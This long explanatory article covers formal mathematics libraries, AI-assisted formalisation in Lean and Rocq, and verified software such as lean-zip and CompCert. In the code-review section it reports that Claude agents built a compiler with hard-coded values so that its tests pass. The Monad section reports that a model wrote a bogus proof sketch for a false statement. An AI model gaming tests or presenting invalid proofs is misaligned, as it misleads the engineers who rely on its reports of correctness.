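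Once a library contains the necessary definitions, checking a new result can be quick. In his blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena Project, 2026), Buzzard describes a 12-page machine-written argument that a mathematician sent him in July 2026. It answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck about group schemes, which are geometric versions of groups. Buzzard refused to read the argument and asked for a Lean version, which Claude Fable produced within four hours. The statement used only concepts from Mathlib, so he needed less than five minutes to confirm that the 1,076-line file proved it.

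### Choosing definitions

Mathlib began in 2017, when Lean's developers moved much of the core library out of the system. According to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl led Mathlib at first, and its users soon took over much of the writing.

Contributors try to make each definition as general as is useful. The `IsEven` of the earlier examples applies only to natural numbers. Mathlib's `Even` applies to any type with an addition, and a is even if a = r + r for some r. The theorem about sums then reads:

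```lean
theorem Even.add {α : Type*} [AddCommSemigroup α] {a b : α} :
    Even a → Even b → Even (a + b)
```

The part in square brackets requires the addition on `α` to be associative and commutative. These properties are enough for the proof, because if a = r + r and b = s + s, then a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). The theorem therefore covers integers, polynomials and matrices. Mathlib has a proof that the product of two squares is a square, and a tool called `to_additive` replaces multiplication with addition to generate the theorem for sums and its proof.

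This definition is so general that it makes every real number even. For example, 3 is even because 3 = 1.5 + 1.5. This does no harm, but anyone who reads `Even x` has to check the type of x to know what the statement means.

### From groups to rings

Mathlib arranges algebraic structures in a hierarchy. In a group written with addition, every element has a negative, so a + b = a + c implies b = c. A ring, such as the integers or the square matrices of a given size, also has a multiplication. Its definition includes the requirement that its addition forms a group, so the cancellation theorem should apply to rings as well. In Lean it does:

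```lean
example {R : Type*} [Ring R] (a b c : R)
    (h : a + b = a + c) : b = c :=
  add_left_cancel h
```

The lemma `add_left_cancel` requires an addition that allows cancellation. When a user applies it to a ring, Lean searches the hierarchy of algebraic structures and finds a path from rings through groups to that property, so the user doesn't have to mention groups. Programmers call this mechanism type classes.

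The search takes longer as the hierarchy grows. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of structures that have both an algebraic operation and an ordering. Mathlib used to have a separate class for each combination, such as ordered groups, linearly ordered groups, and the corresponding classes for monoids, which are like groups but without requiring negatives. The number of classes grew with the number of algebraic structures multiplied by the number of types of ordering, and Lean had to search through them even when checking only whether something was a monoid. Yuyang Zhao replaced each combination with three parts: the algebra, the ordering, and a statement that the two are compatible. This cut the time Lean spends on such searches by 20 percent and sped up compilation of the whole library by 6 percent.

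People also have to search the library, which had over 200,000 theorems by April 2026. Theorem names follow a convention that lets users guess them. For example, the name `lt_of_le_of_lt` gives the conclusion, a < c, followed by the assumptions, a ≤ b and b < c.

### One contribution, from proposal to merge

The primality certificates described earlier rely on `lucas_primality`, which proves that n is prime if a suitable base exists. Suppose Mathlib lacked the converse, that every prime has a suitable base, and somebody wanted to add it. (Mathlib in fact has both.)

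The contributor opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect and discuss on the website GitHub. Servers compile the new code together with the library and run linters, programs that look for common problems. In August 2025 Baanen and colleagues counted 36 linters that check each command as Lean processes it and 17 that inspect the finished library. Some enforce layout rules, while others detect assumptions that a proof never uses, which show that the theorem is more general than its author thought. One linter looks for proofs that are likely to break later. For example, the tactic `simp` simplifies a goal with whatever lemmas the library offers, so its result can change when somebody adds a lemma, and a later step that relies on the exact form of that result may then fail.

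A script labels the pull request as number theory and posts a summary that lists any renamed theorems and changed imports. People then review it, and they can concentrate on design because the kernel has already accepted the proof. A reviewer might point out that most of the proof establishes a more general fact already in Mathlib, that the non-zero remainders modulo a prime form a cyclic group. The contributor then shortens the proof and perhaps renames the theorem or moves it to another file.

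Anyone may review a pull request. People who have given useful reviews can recommend a request to the maintainers, who make the final decision. About a third of the requests merged in the year before August 2025 had such a recommendation. Once a maintainer approves a request, a program called bors tests the change against the current library and merges it only if everything still compiles.

The table shows how the library and the queue have grown.

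| Date | Lines of code | People | Open pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 140,000, without blank lines and comments | 73 contributors, 11 maintainers | No figure |
| August 2025 | 1.9 million | About 30 maintainers | About 1,500 |
| 2026 | 2.3 million (summer) | Over 750 contributors (April) | About 3,000, with over 600 active in the review queue (September) |

In roughly a year, the number of open requests doubled while Mathlib grew by about a fifth. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library with money from the financier Alex Gerko, aims for a response within a week in 90 percent of review rounds, but a request that needs several rounds can take much longer.

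### When a definition changes

Contributors often rename, generalise or move existing material, and each change can break code that uses it. When somebody renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one. Changing a definition is harder, because the proofs that depend on it may need new arguments.

The largest repair so far was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which are in effect different languages. Carneiro wrote a program that translated what it could, and the community finished translating about a million lines over ten months. To save time, they marked awkward passages with notes. More than 5,000 notes had accumulated by the summer of 2023, and about 1,500 remained two years later.

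Projects outside Mathlib have to keep up with new versions of Lean and Mathlib on their own. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of independent Lean projects that Ilin runs with AI agents. When the agents moved it from Lean 4.32 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 100 of its 143 projects stopped compiling. A later update broke only 3 of 148, but the one after that broke 97 of 191. Ilin discloses that AI wrote almost all of the paper apart from its first page, but the failure counts come from rerunning old builds and from logs, so others could repeat them.

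### Rocq's separate libraries

Rocq users have spread their mathematics over several libraries. The standard library covers numbers, lists and basic logic, and Mathematical Components (MathComp) covers algebra and finite groups. Packages such as Flocq and Interval have their own maintainers and release dates. A distribution called the Rocq Platform collects package versions that work together.

MathComp grew out of Gonthier's formalisations of the four-colour theorem and the odd-order theorem. The odd-order theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that one can build it in steps from commutative groups. Walter Feit and John Thompson published the 255-page proof in 1963. Gonthier's team finished formalising it in 2012, after six years. They spent much of that time on linear algebra, Galois theory and the theory of characters, which they needed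 before they could begin the main argument. Baanen and colleagues put MathComp at about 150,000 lines, less than a tenth of Mathlib, and the odd-order proof at a similar size.

Separate libraries can define the same idea differently. In Rocq's standard library, n is even if n = 2m for some m. MathComp has a function `odd` that returns true or false, and n is even if the result is false. MathComp's developers prefer definitions that compute, because the kernel can then do routine reasoning by calculation. But a theorem about one definition doesn't apply to the other until somebody proves that the two are equivalent. That proof takes a few lines for even numbers, but much more for the real numbers, which several Rocq libraries construct in different ways.

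Mathlib's reviewers try to keep out such duplicates, so a number theorist can use a theorem from analysis without translating it. But everyone has to accept the same design decisions, wait for the same reviewers, and adapt when a basic definition changes. The maintainers of a Rocq package can redesign it without asking anyone else, although their users then have to adapt.

Moving theorems between Lean and Rocq is possible in principle, since their logics are similar. Gaëtan Gilbert has written a Rocq plugin that reads exported Lean proof terms and checks them with Rocq's kernel. It puts Lean's statements in `SProp`, a Rocq universe where, as in Lean, any two proofs of the same statement are equal. An imported theorem about natural numbers still uses Lean's definition of them, which somebody has to connect to Rocq's own. For a theorem that depends on thousands of definitions, making these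 connections could be most of the work. Moving theorems from Rocq to Lean has further obstacles, because Lean's kernel has no counterpart to Rocq's modules or built-in recursive functions.

### Blueprints

A large formalisation needs a plan that many people can follow. A blueprint provides one by outlining the proof in ordinary mathematical language, divided into definitions and lemmas. Each item links to its formal version and to the items it depends on. Software draws the items as a graph and colours them to show which ones people can already state formally and which they have proved. Massot wrote the tool that most Lean projects use.

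Fermat's Last Theorem shows how such a plan divides the work. It states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles's proof has roughly these parts:

- **Reduction.** It is enough to treat n = 4 and odd primes, because every n > 2 is a multiple of one of these. If n = kp, then aⁿ = (aᵏ)ᵖ, so a solution for n gives a solution for p.
- **Small cases.** Fermat dealt with n = 4 and Euler with n = 3.
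- **Frey curve.** For a prime p of at least 5, a solution would give an elliptic curve with the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
- **Mazur.** Barry Mazur's work limits which points of finite order such a curve can have.
- **Wiles and Taylor.** The curve must correspond to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
- **Ribet.** Given Mazur's result, Kenneth Ribet's theorem turns this modular form into one of a kind that does not exist. So there was no solution.

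Each part relies only on the statements of the other parts. Somebody can formalise Ribet's theorem while the part by Wiles and Taylor still has `sorry` in place of a proof. Tao called this "decoupling" in a post that John D. Cook quotes on his blog. People can prove a lemma without understanding the whole argument, and mathematicians who understand it can improve the blueprint without knowing Lean.

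Definitions usually come first here too. On his blog kirancodes, Kiran Gopinathan describes how one project's graph changed over time. For a while, the number of items that people could not yet state kept growing, and most of the proving came late.

### Sphere packing

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that non-overlapping balls of equal size can fill at most π⁴/384, or about 25 percent, of eight-dimensional space. An arrangement with this density was already known, so the problem was to show that no arrangement is denser.

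Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had found that a single function could serve as a certificate. Suppose a suitably well-behaved function f and its Fourier transform both equal 1 at the origin, f is never positive at distance r or more from the origin, and the Fourier transform is never negative. Then no packing has a density greater than the volume of a ball of radius r/2. Viazovska constructed such a function with r = √2, and in eight dimensions a ball of radius √2/2 has volume π⁴/384. Checking her certificate requires Fourier analysis and the theory of modular forms, and Mathlib had only part of what the proof needed.

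Viazovska and several colleagues began formalising the eight-dimensional theorem in 2024, with a blueprint. In February 2026 Gauss, an AI system from the company Math Inc., completed the formal proof and then formalised the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions. People had already planned the eight-dimensional work and written many of its definitions, so it tested how well a machine could finish a well-prepared project.

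AI has also left people with a great deal of code that nobody wrote by hand. De Moura writes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that when AI generates more than 200,000 lines, people need tools to see and understand what it built. The Lean FRO is developing a new kind of blueprint for this purpose, in which Lean also checks the blueprint's own code.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

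Claude did much more of the work in the Fermat formalisation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to 7–17 August 2026. Claude built on Mathlib and two earlier formalisation projects, including the one Buzzard leads.

The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had built with colleagues. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the platform, says people and agents can work in parallel on a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs.

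This is close to a blueprint that the agents extend themselves, and they used the graph to decide what to prove next. The platform also keeps a plain-language description of each statement so that an agent can find a lemma another agent has already proved. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, so a file that uses a theorem needs only the statement. That file can compile before the proof is finished and does not have to be recompiled when the proof changes.

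Peng's mathematical advice was limited to occasional remarks about priorities, such as to finish Mazur's theorem soon. Anthropic credits Prove2Me with much of the success, which is plausible, but Anthropic has not reported a controlled comparison. In a smaller experiment, agents on three personal subscriptions used the platform to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

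Buzzard compiled the Fermat code himself. He also asked an agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor part of a proof, in case one of them exploited a flaw in Lean. According to The Next Web, the agent found about 100 such lines, which only defined a convenience tactic. He thinks we learned nothing new about mathematics from the result, since he was already 99.9 percent sure that Wiles's proof was correct.

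Buzzard's own project continues, with funding until September 2029. It follows a more modern route that he and Taylor planned, while Claude followed a 1995 exposition (Xena's *FLT*). Buzzard's grant also commits him to submitting the foundational number theory to Mathlib and writing a guide that lets people explore the proof.

### Why correct code can be hard to reuse

After looking at the Fermat proof, Buzzard said that machine-written formalisations were now robust enough to build on. The proof itself provides some evidence for this, since it is many layers deep and uses nearly all the theorems the agents proved. The code is harder for other people to reuse, because it is nearly six times as long as Mathlib and takes almost twenty times as long to compile. None of it can enter Mathlib as it stands. The maintainers don't accept reviews by AI, and human reviewers are reluctant to spend time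 on AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor.

van Doorn and Ebner (2020), in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*, pointed out well before this that logical coherence is only one of the properties people want from a library. Imagine that one agent proves `even_add` for natural numbers, another proves it for integers, and a third does so with its own definition of "even" and an uninformative name. All three proofs are correct. But somebody who needs the theorem for polynomials can't use any of them, and somebody who could use one may never find it.

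In June 2026, Buzzard saw a larger case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks to formalise a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. He called the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent", but it contained hard theorems of global class field theory that had seemed out of reach a year earlier. Number theorists would like to use those theorems, but they first have to find them, check the definitions, and separate them from the rest of the code.

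### Libraries that machines write and review

Several projects try to solve this problem without going through Mathlib's queue.

| Project | Who writes the mathematics | Who reviews it | Who repairs it when Lean changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People, who must disclose any use of AI and understand what they submit | People | The community |
| Tau Ceti | AI systems, following roadmaps by people | AI systems, following rules by people | AI systems |
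| Lean Pool | People and AI systems | Automated checks and AI reviewers, with people overseeing merges | AI agents, with people overseeing merges |
| Palomar | People and AI systems | Proof checkers and automated reviewers | The authors, who resubmit |

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative launched Tau Ceti in July 2026. Its founders want one coherent library of the basic material that research depends on, and they leave digesting and explaining mathematics to human-run libraries. People write roadmaps for areas such as partial differential equations. AI workers write the code, adding at most 3,000 lines per request, and other AI systems review it. The reviewers are told to look for misformalisations, statements that are only vacuously true, and "pushing around the lump in the carpet", which presumably means hiding the hard part of a theorem in a definition or an assumption. Mathlib's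 contributors may adapt material from Tau Ceti, but Tau Ceti won't submit any to Mathlib.

The founders accept that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They expect trust to grow as later work proves more theorems about these definitions, as happens in ordinary mathematics. This will catch many errors, provided the later theorems test the definition. The theorem about sums would not expose the faulty `IsEven` from earlier, but an attempt to prove that 3 is not even would. People who write roadmaps can help by including theorems of that kind.

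It is hard to tell how good the AI reviewers are. Ilin notes that nobody independently checked whether the reviews were accurate. Lean Pool has kept 285 reports from its first review service, at a median estimated price of 20 cents, and six with price estimates from a newer service, at about $89.

Palomar is a registry, so it doesn't try to make its entries fit together. Tao writes in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, that it is needed because people who don't know Lean well find it hard to tell whether a collection of files proves what its authors claim. The submission template puts the statement in a short file for people to read, keeps the proof elsewhere, and uses Comparator to check that the two match. Authors also record how much of the work they automated. Readers can rely on an entry when citing a result, but Palomar doesn't update an entry's code for later versions of Lean.

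Other projects give up even more human review. LeanFrontier accepts contributions from people and machines, and according to its documentation, "Nobody reads the mathematics before it lands." In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman discusses a proposal for a "merely-true" library that would tolerate duplicates, narrow theorems and missing documentation. At each new version of Lean, the library's maintainers would update it and delete every file that no longer compiled. That would take little work, but Lean Pool's record suggests that a single update could break a large part of the library. Any file that imports a deleted one would also stop compiling, so one broken lemma could lead to the deletion of every file that depends on it.

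## Can software written by a model be proved correct?

Proving software correct involves a program, a formal specification of what the program must do, and a proof that the program meets the specification. A model can write all three. The kernel checks the proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or the program, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification describes the right behavior.

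A very small example in Lean contains all three:

```lean
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a < b then b else a

theorem larger_spec (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The definition is the program, which returns the larger of two numbers. The theorem's statement is the specification, and the tactics build the proof by handling the program's two branches separately. The proof covers every pair of numbers, whereas tests could cover only some of them.

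But this specification is weak, meaning a wrong program can also satisfy it. If `larger` returned a + b, the result would still be at least a and at least b, and Lean would accept a proof of the same statement. Adding the requirement that the result equals a or b fixes this, because only the larger number meets both requirements. Specifications of real software are rarely this easy to complete.

### Writing the program in the proof assistant

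The program can be written in Lean or Rocq, as `larger` is. The theorem is then about the actual function the programmer wrote, though anyone who runs the program also relies on the compiler or on Rocq's extraction.

CompCert, the C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote in Rocq, has long been the standard for this kind of work. Its main theorem is that if CompCert compiles a C program that has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code behaves as the C program should. Undefined behaviour means operations, such as reading past the end of an array, for which the C standard allows anything to happen. To state the theorem, the developers needed formal models of both C and assembly language, and an error in either could make the theorem misleading. According to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the proofs took six person-years and 100,000 lines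 of Rocq, eight times as much as the compiler itself.

CompCert's correctness theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program with an error message would also satisfy it. People know that CompCert does compile useful programs because they have used it to do so.

SampCert, a library for privacy-preserving statistics, is written in Lean but doesn't use Lean's compiler. Its developers wrote their own tool to turn the Lean code into the program that Amazon runs in its AWS Clean Rooms service, so users have to trust that tool instead. SampCert generates random noise with an exact distribution, which is hard to test because a slightly wrong distribution looks much like the right one. According to slides from Lean (2026), the proof is more than 12,000 lines long and uses Fourier analysis from Mathlib.

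### Translating existing code

Most software is written in other languages, and few companies would rewrite it in Lean. They can instead translate the code into the proof assistant, prove theorems about the translation, and keep running the original.

Aeneas does this for Rust, whose compiler tracks which part of a program may change each piece of data. This lets Aeneas turn code that modifies memory into functions that return new values. For example, a Rust function that adds one to a number in place becomes a Lean function that takes the old number and returns the new one, or an error if the result is too large for its type. Hax, another translator, handles a subset of Rust and can produce code for several proof assistants, including Rocq and Lean.

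Users have to trust the translator as well as the Rust compiler. If the translator handled overflow incorrectly, someone could prove a theorem about the Lean version that is false of the program people run. The translation also leaves out properties such as running time, which a mathematical function doesn't have. A theorem about the Lean version therefore cannot show that a cryptographic routine takes the same time for every secret key, and attackers can sometimes work out a key from differences in timing.

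Aeneas also covers only safe Rust. Programmers can mark code as unsafe to do things that the compiler cannot check, and according to Lean's slides, such code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem. A team at Google is building Anneal, a tool for verifying unsafe code. Developers write Lean specifications in the comments of their Rust code, and if they cannot prove that an unsafe operation is correct, they can declare its specification as an axiom.

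The blockchain company Category Labs uses a different method for C++. A framework called BRiCk copies the program's syntax tree into Rocq as data, and separate rules define what each kind of C++ statement does. The translator does very little, so it is easier to trust. But C++ is a complicated language, and the rules have to describe it correctly. The proofs also have to deal with pointers and memory directly.

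| Method | Example | What users have to trust besides the proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Write in Rocq, extract to OCaml | CompCert | The extraction, and OCaml's compiler and runtime |
| Write in Lean and compile | lean-zip | Lean's compiler and runtime |
| Translate Rust into Lean functions | SymCrypt, with Aeneas | The translator and the Rust compiler |
| Copy C++ syntax into Rocq | Monad, with BRiCk | The copying tool, the rules for C++ and the C++ compiler |

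### lean-zip

The best-known program that a model both wrote and proved correct is lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. The original is in C and is part of countless other programs. In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert it with minimal guidance, as described by de Moura, in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. Claude first wrote a readable implementation of the compression format and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then proved theorems about the code. With shorter names, the most important one is:

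```lean
theorem lean_zip_round_trip
    (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Compressing any data smaller than 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes) and then decompressing it returns the original data at every compression level. Compression levels let users choose between speed and smaller files.

The size limit comes from how the program is shown to terminate, not from the zlib format. Lean requires every function to terminate, and a common way to guarantee this is to give a function "fuel", a counter that goes down with each recursive call. Claude chose an amount of fuel that it could prove sufficient for data below the limit. The program may well work for larger files, but the theorem does not cover them.

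de Moura still showed the limit in slides of 8 May 2026. By 4 June, Lean's slides had a more general version, in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size. Such a maximum is also useful in practice, because a small malicious file can otherwise expand until it fills the computer's memory.

Senjak (2018) had already proved a theorem of this kind in his doctoral thesis. He formalised the underlying DEFLATE format in Coq, wrote a compressor, and proved that decompression reverses compression, but he had trouble with memory use and running time. lean-zip was new in that a general-purpose model did nearly all the work.

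### Which useless compressors do the theorems exclude?

The round-trip theorem does not mention the size of the compressed data. This pair of functions, which simply return their input, satisfies the same specification:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (_ : UInt8) : ByteArray :=
  data

def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray :=
  .ok data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
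    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data := rfl
```

The proof is a single word and needs no size limit. Claude also proved round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE data and for the gzip format, but functions that copy their input would satisfy those theorems too.

Ruling out a compressor that just copies its input requires a theorem about the format. DEFLATE divides data into blocks, and each block starts with three bits. The first indicates whether the block is the last one, and the other two give its type. Type 11 is invalid. If the compressor copied a file consisting of the single byte 11111111, the output would therefore be invalid DEFLATE data.

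lean-zip has such theorems. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a set of notes for AI agents working on the library, describes theorems for the individual compression levels, which state that the compressor produces a specific structure of bits. One example is `deflateFixed_spec`, for the level that uses a code fixed by the standard. The tests exclude copying as well, because a decompressor that returned its input would fail on any ordinary compressed file.

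As printed in the notes, another theorem, `deflateRaw_pad`, states that one can divide the output into content and padding, with fewer than eight bits of padding. This is true of any output, since one can call all of it content and leave the padding empty. The theorem may still be a useful step in a longer proof, but someone who only counted theorems would give it too much weight.

Following the format does not guarantee compression either. A DEFLATE block of type "stored" contains the original bytes with a five-byte header. lean-zip produces such blocks at level 0, which users sometimes want for data that is already compressed. A program that did so at every level would satisfy the round-trip theorem and always produce valid DEFLATE data, but it would turn a file of 1,000 bytes into one of 1,005. Theorems that require another type of block at the higher levels exclude this program, but another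 type of block isn't necessarily smaller. In the fixed code, for instance, every literal byte takes eight or nine bits, so the output only shrinks if the compressor finds repeated passages and replaces them with references to earlier ones.

No lossless compressor can shrink every input, so the problem can't be fixed by proving that the output is always smaller. There are 256 one-byte files and only one shorter file, the empty one. If a compressor shrank all 256, they would all become the empty file and nobody could recover the originals. The DEFLATE standard, as reproduced by Project Nayuki, makes the same point and gives the format's worst case as five extra bytes for every 32 KiB block. One could prove that lean-zip never adds more than this, but the program that only stores data might satisfy that theorem too.

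More informative theorems are possible for parts of the process. Reservoir's *huffman* (2026) lists a Lean package with a proof that Huffman coding, one of the steps in DEFLATE, is optimal, meaning that no other code of the same kind could represent symbols with the given frequencies in fewer bits. The notes on lean-zip list no theorem bounding how well the whole program compresses. Users mostly want to know how much it shrinks typical files, and measuring that is easier than defining "typical" in Lean.

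### Bugs near the proved code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how Kiran Gopinathan had Claude attack lean-zip over a weekend in April 2026. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification would not lead Claude to give up. Claude mostly used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and looking for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed more than 105 million executions. They found two bugs but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

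One bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, about which Claude had proved nothing. An archive records the size of each compressed file it contains, and lean-zip tried to set aside that much memory without checking whether the archive was long enough. A 156-byte archive with a false recorded size of several exabytes could crash the program.

The other bug was an overflow in Lean's runtime, different from the one Selsam found later. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. On a 64-bit computer, numbers start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The runtime would then write what it read from the file into that space and overwrite other data. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was under way when Gopinathan published his account.

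Neither bug contradicts the round-trip theorem, which concerns Lean functions for compressing and decompressing data. One bug is in a different function, and the other is in C++ code that the compiled program calls. But the same number in an archive's header could trigger both. A specification requiring the archive reader never to request more bytes than the file contains would have protected lean-zip's users from both bugs, although the C++ bug would still have put other Lean programs at risk.

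Similarly, testers in 2011 found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in the optimisation passes that its developers had proved correct, according to kirancodes.me.

The lack of memory errors in lean-zip is encouraging but weak evidence for the value of its proofs. Lean, unlike C, normally prevents a program from reading or writing outside an array, even if nobody has proved a theorem about the program. zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists several memory errors fixed in the C version, including one that could write up to 8 MB beyond the end of a 32 KB buffer. Rewriting zlib in any memory-safe language would have prevented most errors of this kind. The round-trip theorem rules out a different kind of error, in which the program runs normally but returns the wrong data.

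### Proving a design and proving its code

Category Labs' work on its blockchain, Monad, involves a larger and less tidy system. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before carrying them out, and they decide which transactions to accept using account balances that are a few blocks old. Suppose Alice's old balance was enough to pay the fee for a transaction, but she has since spent the money. When the computers reach her transaction, she can't pay, and at the time of the company's report this would have stopped the whole chain. To prevent this, Monad reserves up to 10 units of its currency in each account for fees.

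Category Labs proved in Rocq that there will be enough funds to pay the fee for any transaction the network accepts. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and people did it by hand because the AI models of the time were not good enough. The company expects it would now take less than one person-week. Both figures are for a mathematical model of the design and exclude work on the C++ code.

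The proof exposed a mistake before anyone had written that code. The design document required a check on the balance of whoever sent a transaction, but one user's transaction could set off a program that emptied another user's account. The designers changed the check to cover every affected account that might later have to pay a fee.

The code then had a bug that was not in the model. Another recently added feature had changed what reading a balance meant, and the new check did not account for this. One computer on the test network crashed as a result. The company has since proved that the C++ function for this check matches the model, and says that such a proof would have caught the bug. The proof still assumes seven properties of the rest of the system, and nobody has verified the Rust code that decides which transactions to accept.

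A proof about another part of the C++ code exposed undefined behaviour. The program stored two 32-byte arrays next to each other and read all 64 bytes through a pointer to the first. The bytes were in the right place, but C++ does not allow a program to reach one array through a pointer to another, and a compiler may assume that programs obey this rule. In a small example with the same mistake, the company's engineers overwrote 123 with 0, and the compiled program still returned 123.

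The company also compared proof with review by a model. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the 32-byte problem, even when told to look for undefined behaviour, though it did find a bug in a function that the company had not proved correct. It also missed the balance bug in repeated reviews of the code. When given the formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it wrote a bogus one, but when then asked for a counterexample, it found the bug. The company acknowledges that it ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions. It also sees a practical advantage in asking for counterexamples first, since agents can spend days trying to prove a false statement.

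### How much can models prove?

The most systematic evidence comes from Tu and colleagues, who built an agent called AutoRocq. They took 131 short C programs, averaging 43 lines, from SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools. A language model first proposed loop invariants, which are facts that remain true each time a loop repeats. Frama-C, an existing tool that cannot find these invariants by itself, then turned questions about each program into Rocq statements, such as "this calculation never overflows".

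After the researchers excluded trivial lemmas, 641 remained. AutoRocq proved 30.9 percent of them, while the best of the five earlier systems tested proved about 28 percent. On 1,717 lemmas from mathematics and other existing Rocq projects, AutoRocq proved 48 percent. In a case study on memory management in the Linux kernel, it proved 12 lemmas, while the other systems proved between 2 and 10.

These are percentages of lemmas. The share of programs that AutoRocq fully verified could be much lower, because each program produced almost five lemmas on average and is verified only when all of them are proved. On the other hand, AutoRocq used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

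More recent examples suggest models can do much more, but most come from single projects with no comparison group. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that ten agents built a small verified programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify part of the smart-contract language Move in 27 working days. Lean's slides give an estimate of five to six months for the same work without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies, one of which took him two days.

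SymCrypt, Microsoft's core cryptographic library, is perhaps the most important industrial case. Engineers are rewriting it in Rust and verifying it in Lean with Aeneas. They verify the code as programmers write it, including new versions for particular processors. Son Ho, who works on the project, says in Lean's slides, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The slides do not show how much of the library is finished or how much work it took, so the project is hard to compare with the others.

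A test in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) shows that even a very specific specification can miss something. The programmer wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder uses a table to move between numbered states. For each state, the table gives a symbol to output, a number of bits to read, and a starting number. The decoder adds those bits to the starting number to find its next state. In an example with 16 states, five states output the symbol B, and they lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. So for each possible next state, exactly one of the B states leads there.

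Several models proved that this holds for every symbol and every table the program builds, along with three simpler properties. They each needed about 20 minutes and a fraction of the monthly allowance on a $20 subscription. This is a large change from seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. But the models had to rewrite the table-building code to make the proof easier, and the finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one.

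The four properties still do not determine the table. Swapping two entries would leave all four true, but the decoder would then interpret the state numbers differently from the compressor and return the wrong data. The Zstandard standard includes three sample tables, which the programmer used as ordinary tests, and these would probably reveal such an error. The theorem also applies only when the program builds a table, so, as with CompCert, a program that always failed would satisfy it.

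In these cases people chose what to prove. VERINA, a 2025 benchmark by Zhe Ye and colleagues, tests whether models can also write the specification. It contains 189 programming tasks in Lean and scores the code, the specification and the proof separately. The best model at the time wrote correct code for most tasks and adequate specifications for about half, but completed fewer than 5 percent of the proofs on a single attempt. The projects from 2026 suggest that proofs are no longer so far behind, but they provide less evidence about whether specifications have improved.

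Lean Squad, an experiment at GitHub, has models write both the specifications and the proofs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that the experiment produced more than 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of its usefulness than the number of theorems, since a model can prove any number of statements like `deflateRaw_pad`.

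### Should proof replace code review?

de Moura argues that it should, at least for software where bugs are expensive. Google and Microsoft report that AI writes 25 to 30 percent of their new code, and programmers increasingly accept such code without reading it. Tests are a poor substitute because a model can write code to suit them. He gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Claude agents wrote for Anthropic, which he says contains fixed values that make the tests pass. A proof covers every input, and models have made proofs much cheaper. He concludes that models should have to prove their code correct.

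The usual objection is that somebody has to write the specification, which may be as hard as writing the program. De Moura accepts that writing specifications will become engineers' main work, but thinks it is easier than writing fast code. As a shortcut, he also proposes using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification and having the model prove that a fast one gives the same results. This method is being used for an optimised version of lean-zip.

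This is a good answer when a simple program or a written standard already exists. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* goes further and claims that one can generate specifications for a whole class of tasks without extra human effort for each. This is plausible for translating or speeding up code, where the requirement is always that the new program behaves like the old one. But the new program must then also reproduce the old one's bugs.

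New designs are harder, because there is nothing to copy. Category Labs' theorem about fees would also be true of a blockchain that never accepted a transaction. The real system does accept transactions, but an internal review found that it was cancelling some unnecessarily. The engineers now think they should also have proved that the system cancels a transaction only if letting it through could leave a later one unable to pay, but they recognised this only after people had seen the problem.

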